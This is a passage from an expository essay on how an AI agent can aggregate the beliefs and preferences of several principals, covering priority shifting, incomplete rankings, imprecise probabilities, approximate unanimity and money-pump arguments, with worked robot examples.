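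wⱼ δⱼⁿ Pⱼ(o | a)

After each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor and by the probability the principal gave to the latest observation. Only the predictions change the relative weights when the discount factors are equal, as in Critch's theorem, and only the discount factors do when all the principals make the same predictions, as in Pitis's.

Suppose a coin decides who gets an hour of the robot's time tomorrow. Alice expects it to land heads with probability 70 percent, and Bob with probability 50 percent. The hour is worth 10 to either of them, their starting weights are equal, and their daily discount factors are 0.90 and 0.95. Today, a promise of the hour if the coin lands heads is worth 0.7 × 0.90 × 10 = 6.30 to Alice and 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 = 4.75 to Bob. A promise of the hour if it lands tails is worth 2.70 to Alice and 4.75 to Bob. The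 robot should therefore promise the hour to Alice if the coin lands heads and to Bob if it lands tails. Tomorrow, Alice's and Bob's weights will be 0.63 and 0.475 after heads, or 0.27 and 0.475 after tails, so the robot will keep its promise.

The two factors look alike because one can treat a discount factor as a forecast. Someone who doesn't discount at all but thinks there is a 10 percent chance each night that everything will end ranks policies exactly as Alice does. That person expects to observe the next morning with a probability of 90 percent. Bob's discount factor corresponds to a probability of 95 percent, so each new morning is slight evidence for Bob's model over Alice's. On this reading, Pitis's rule is a case of priority shifting in which the principals disagree about how likely the next day is to arrive.

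When only beliefs differ, each principal expects their own share of the weight to rise or stay the same, but an impatient principal can expect it to fall. With the figures above, Alice expects her share to rise from 0.50 to 0.51 after one toss. If her discount factor were 0.80, she would expect it to fall to 0.48. She would accept this because she cares less about what the robot does later, and in return the robot can do more for her at the start.

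Over many steps, patience and accuracy trade off, as they do in the survival index for traders. If the coin really lands heads 70 percent of the time, Alice's accuracy raises the log of the ratio of her weight to Bob's by 0.082 per toss on average, and her impatience lowers it by 0.054. After 100 tosses, her weight is typically about 17 times Bob's, compared with 3,700 times if they were equally patient.

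## Agents with incomplete rankings or approximate unanimity

An agent that adds up its principals' expected utilities needs starting weights, and no theorem determines them. The agent can avoid choosing weights by ranking one option at least as high as another exactly when every principal does. It then satisfies the ex ante Pareto condition by definition, however much its principals disagree. In effect, it ranks two options only if every choice of weights puts them in the same order.

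The drawback is that this agent doesn't rank two options when its principals disagree about which is better. If sorting the garage is worth 4 to each owner, the robot prefers a coin toss between planting and cleaning to sorting the garage, because the toss is worth 5 to each. But it doesn't rank planting against cleaning, or sorting the garage against either.

### Keeping each belief with its utility

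For Dick and Jane, this agent has two outlooks, one combining Dick's probability and utility and the other combining Jane's. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A representation of partially ordered preferences*, prove that preferences of this general kind correspond to a set of expected utilities. With two further axioms, each member of the set pairs a probability with a utility function that hardly depends on the state.

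The example of Dick and Jane shows why a seemingly simpler approach fails, in which the agent keeps separate lists of beliefs and utilities and prefers an option only if it does better under every combination of the two. The table gives the values of the two options from their impossibility proof, with option A's chance of the best prize raised to 4 percent.

| Probability of E | Utility of r | Value of A | Value of B |
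|---|---|---|---|
| Dick's (0.1) | Dick's (0.1) | 0.0440 | 0.0395 |
| Jane's (0.3) | Jane's (0.4) | 0.1240 | 0.1205 |
| Dick's (0.1) | Jane's (0.4) | 0.0680 | 0.0935 |
| Jane's (0.3) | Dick's (0.1) | 0.0520 | 0.0785 |

Dick and Jane both prefer A to B. An agent that also uses the last two rows leaves A and B unranked, because those rows pair one person's belief with the other's utility, a combination that neither of them holds. To respect their shared preferences, the agent has to pair each person's belief only with that person's own utility.

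### Principals who are unsure of the odds

Principals may not have precise probabilities. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, give the example of a European climate policy. The French government puts the chance of at least 4°C of warming under the policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60 percent. The European Commission has to evaluate the policy for both.

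In their model, which builds on work by Truman Bewley, a principal has one utility function and a set of plausible probabilities. The principal prefers an option if its expected utility is higher under every plausible probability, and otherwise leaves the options unranked. The agent's preferences have the same form. Suppose each principal cares about some pair of outcomes that leaves all the others indifferent. Danan and colleagues prove that the agent respects every preference the principals share exactly when two conditions hold:

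- Its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.
- Every probability it considers plausible is also plausible to each principal with a positive weight.

To give weight to both governments, the Commission must therefore stay between 40 and 50 percent.

Suppose Alice considers a 50 to 80 percent chance of a dry afternoon plausible, and Bob considers 30 to 60 percent plausible. If each prefers an option under every probability in their own range, both prefer it at 55 percent. A weighted sum of their expected utilities, calculated at 55 percent, is then also higher for that option.

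But if the agent also considered a 45 percent chance of a dry afternoon plausible, it could violate a shared preference. For example, Alice might be offered a bet in which she gains 10 if the afternoon is dry and loses 9 if it rains, while Bob is indifferent. The bet is worth at least 0.5 to Alice under every probability in her range. But at 45 percent it is worth −0.45, so the agent would not rank it above no bet.

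Danan and colleagues note that ranges can overlap when people have different but compatible evidence, or when they share a model they don't fully trust. If no probability is plausible to everyone, at least one principal must get zero weight. A principal who is certain of a single probability can determine the agent's probability. If Alice is certain the chance is 55 percent and has a positive weight, the agent must adopt 55 percent, however wide Bob's range is. If she is certain it is 80 percent, which is outside Bob's range, the agent must give one of them zero weight.

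Danan and colleagues prove that when all the principals have precise forecasts, even an agent that is allowed an imprecise one must have a single probability, so the original impossibility still applies. An agent that ranks options only by unanimity avoids it because it also has several utility functions, each with its own belief.

For principals whose ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues suggest applying the Pareto condition only to options whose outcomes everyone values the same way. The agent's utility is again a weighted sum, but its plausible probabilities can now be any weighted averages of the principals' plausible ones. The Commission could use figures from 10 to 60 percent, even if the French range were only 10 to 30 percent. *Robust Social Planning* also points out that the belief-neutral criterion used to reject the pillow bet is a special case of this approach for principals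 with single probabilities.

### Degrees of plausibility

In this model, a probability is either plausible or not. Kensei Nakamura allows for degrees of plausibility in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* Each principal assigns every probability p a number c(p), which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The principal considers one option at least as good as another if, for every p, the first option's expected utility is no more than c(p) below the second's.

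Let c₀ be the agent's function, and let cᵢ and aᵢ be principal i's function and weight. If the agent respects the principals' shared preferences, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs, and for every p

c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p)

The agent must consider some probability most plausible, so c₀ is zero at that probability. Then cᵢ must also be zero there for every principal with a positive weight. So unless all the principals share a most plausible probability, the agent must give at least one of them zero weight.

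A difference of one percentage point is enough to cause this. Suppose Alice considers a 60 percent chance of a dry afternoon most plausible and Bob considers 59 percent most plausible. Let Alice's c(p) be 100(p − 0.6)², so that she tolerates an expected loss of 0.01 at 59 percent. If the agent, like Bob, considers 59 percent most plausible, it tolerates no expected loss there. Suppose a bet gives Alice 0.81 if it is dry, takes 1.19 from her if it rains, and doesn't affect Bob. At 59 percent, its expected loss is 0.01, exactly Alice's limit, and at every other probability the expected result is better than her limit. Alice therefore considers the bet at least as good as no bet, and Bob is indifferent, but the agent considers it worse.

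Preferences of this kind can also violate transitivity and independence. Nakamura accepts this as the price of representing degrees of plausibility.

### When principals reserve judgment

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, propose a condition that takes into account principals' inability to rank some options. If no principal considers one option at least as good as another, the agent must not consider it at least as good either.

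In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both consider any probability from 20 to 80 percent plausible for the state that favours Ann. At 80 percent, the reform's expected value is 10 for Ann, and at 20 percent it is 10 for Bob. Neither therefore considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, so the agent must not either. But with equal weights, the reform's total value is −40 in both states, so an agent that uses this total ranks the status quo higher whatever it believes.

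Kurata and Nakamura prove that an agent with a single utility function can give positive weight to several principals under this condition only if they all have the same single probability. If a principal with positive weight has a range of probabilities, the agent must use that principal's utilities alone. The difficulty with Ann and Bob is another case of spurious unanimity, because Ann relies on one end of the range and Bob on the other, even though they have the same range.

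The impossibility disappears if the condition covers only options whose outcomes the principals value alike. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70 percent likely. Ann considers probabilities of 60 to 80 percent plausible for the first state, and Bob considers 20 to 30 percent plausible, so neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo. The restricted condition of Danan and colleagues would still allow the agent to assign the first state a probability of 80 percent and favour the reform.

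Kurata and Nakamura's restricted condition prevents this. Whenever we choose one plausible probability from each principal, the agent must consider some weighted average of them plausible. If we choose 60 percent from Ann and 30 percent from Bob, the agent must consider some figure between the two plausible, and the reform loses at any such figure. If the principals all have the same set of probabilities, an agent that meets both restricted conditions must also adopt that set.

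Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the unrestricted condition to principals who agree on the probabilities but are unsure what they want. Each principal has a set of utility functions and ranks two lotteries only if all the functions in the set agree. The agent can also have several utility functions. If there are two outcomes that every function ranks the same way, the condition holds exactly when each combination of the principals' utility functions has some weighted sum in the agent's set.

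For example, suppose Alice and Bob are each unsure whether sorting the garage is worth 4 or 6. The coin toss between planting and cleaning is worth 5 to each, so neither ranks the toss against sorting the garage. The usual Pareto condition would let the agent assume that sorting the garage is worth 4 to each and prefer the toss. Under the new condition, the agent must also consider that it may be worth 6 to each, so it must leave the two options unranked too.

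### Respecting shared preferences approximately

Most of these results require the agent to respect every shared preference exactly, so a difference of one percentage point can force it to ignore a principal. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Leandro Nascimento relaxes this requirement. If every principal considers x at least as good as y, the agent's utility for x may fall below its utility for y by at most a small number ε. Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when the agent's utility is within ε/2 of some constant plus a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights.

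The designer's bonus for compromise is a simple example. Suppose the garage is worth 5 to each owner and the weights are equal. The robot should then value planting, cleaning and the garage at 10 each, but its designer sets the garage at 11. The robot now values the coin toss at 1 less than the garage, although both owners consider the two equally good. This is its largest violation, so ε is 1. The nearest weighted sum, including the constant, assigns 10.5 to every option, which is within ½ of each of the robot's values.

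The result rests on two related optimization problems. The first is to choose the weights that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the agent's utility. The second is to find the pair of options on which the agent most violates a shared preference. The minimax theorem, which equates such problems under suitable conditions, shows that the smallest distance in the first problem is half the largest violation in the second.

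By the same reasoning, if an agent averages both Dick and Jane's probabilities and their utilities, its value for any option is within 0.015 of the average of their expected utilities. So if both prefer one option to another, the agent's value for the first is at most 0.03 below its value for the second.

This bound covers one comparison, so a robot that makes a thousand separate choices, each with an error of up to 0.03, could lose up to 30 in total. If the options are whole policies, the bound covers everything the robot does. The bound also depends on the agent's utility scale. If utilities run from 0 to 1, setting ε to 1 allows the agent to ignore its principals completely.

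Approximate conditions also offer little protection against neglecting a principal. A robot that copies Alice violates strong Pareto, but it satisfies any approximate version of the condition, however small the allowed error. A designer who relies on approximate unanimity therefore needs a separate guarantee that nobody's weight is close to zero.

### The case against a single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley argues that an AI system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single utility function. Theorems in ethics show that no ranking of outcomes for a whole population can satisfy several plausible moral conditions at once, so any system with such a function must violate at least one of them. The system could instead leave some outcomes unranked, or have a probability distribution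 over several complete rankings.

Unless an agent is certain that a particular condition fails, it must be uncertain about at least two conditions. If it were unsure about only one and certain that its ranking should satisfy the rest, it would give some probability to a ranking that satisfies them all, which the impossibility theorem rules out. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the five conditions, so some condition must have at least a 20 percent chance of failing.

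The theorems about several principals only partly support this argument, because they do not rule out the priority-shifting agent, which still has a single objective. An agent that has a probability distribution over Dick's and Jane's outlooks and maximizes its average expected utility is the same as the priority-shifting agent. Leaving options unranked is therefore the more distinctive of Eckersley's proposals.

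### Choosing between unranked options

An agent with an incomplete ranking still has to choose what to do. It can ask its principals, but their disagreement may be the reason the ranking is incomplete. It can also do nothing, but that is often bad for everyone.

Danan and colleagues show how an agent with one utility function and a range of probabilities can consistently fill the gaps in its ranking. If the completed ranking is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition, the agent values each option somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility. Suppose the robot weights its owners equally and considers a 50 to 60 percent chance of dry weather plausible. Planting is worth between 5 and 6, depending on the probability, and another job is worth 5.5 to Bob in any weather. A cautious robot does Bob's job because it has the better worst case, while a bold robot plants, so the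 robot's attitude to uncertainty determines whom it serves even though the weights are equal.

Other rules can disagree even about which options are permissible. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts three such rules. Suppose the plausible chance of dry weather ranges from 30 to 80 percent, and the agent can choose an option worth 10 if it is dry, one worth 10 if it rains, or one worth 4 for certain.

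- *Γ-maximin* selects the option with the highest minimum expected utility. The minimums are 3, 2 and 4, so it selects the certain 4.
- *Maximality* permits any option that no single alternative beats under every plausible probability. It permits all three.
- *E-admissibility* permits only options that are best under some plausible probability. It excludes the certain 4, because at every probability one of the bets is worth at least 5.

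Comparing options two at a time hides this weakness of the certain 4. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets, its expected payoff is 5 whatever the weather, and the certain 4 loses under every rule.

### Swaps that lead to something worse

An agent that switches freely between options it doesn't rank can also harm its principals over a series of choices. Suppose planting carefully is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, cleaning is worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and planting carelessly is worth 9 to Alice and 0 to Bob. The robot plans to plant carefully. When it gets a chance to switch to cleaning, it takes it, since it doesn't rank the two. It then switches from cleaning to careless planting for the same reason. Alice and Bob would both have preferred the original plan.

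Economists and philosophers call such a series a money pump when someone else profits from it. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. Gustafsson also argues that agents who conform to the theory avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of trades, as long as they use foresight.

Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 forum post, that an agent can avoid such losses without maximizing expected utility. It can follow a rule never to choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The robot that gave up careful planting may then clean, but it must refuse to plant carelessly. It can follow this rule without ranking planting against cleaning, but it has to remember what it turned down. Two robots with the same principals and the same remaining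 options may therefore act differently if they have turned down different options.

A robot could also avoid the loss by keeping its current plan unless a switch is better for everyone. But this can make it miss improvements that take more than one switch. For example, it might refuse to switch to cleaning, even though doing so would later let it switch to an even better way of planting. To find such improvements, it has to compare whole sequences of choices, as the Pareto condition for policies does.

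Thornley's rule prevents the loss in the planting example, but the agent still needs weights. Suppose the robot serves one owner on each of two days. On the first day, serving Alice is worth 10 to her and serving Bob is worth 1 to him. On the second day, serving Alice is worth 1 and serving Bob is worth 10. If the robot treats each day separately, it may serve Bob first and Alice second, so each gets 1 when both could have had 10.

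If the robot applies the rule to whole policies and serves Bob on the first day, it remembers that it gave up the policy worth 10 to each person. It must then serve Bob again, which gives him 11 and Alice nothing. None of the available policies is better for both, but this one has the highest weighted sum among them only if Bob's weight is at least ten times Alice's. Those weights result from an arbitrary choice between two options the robot had left unranked, not from a choice of weights.
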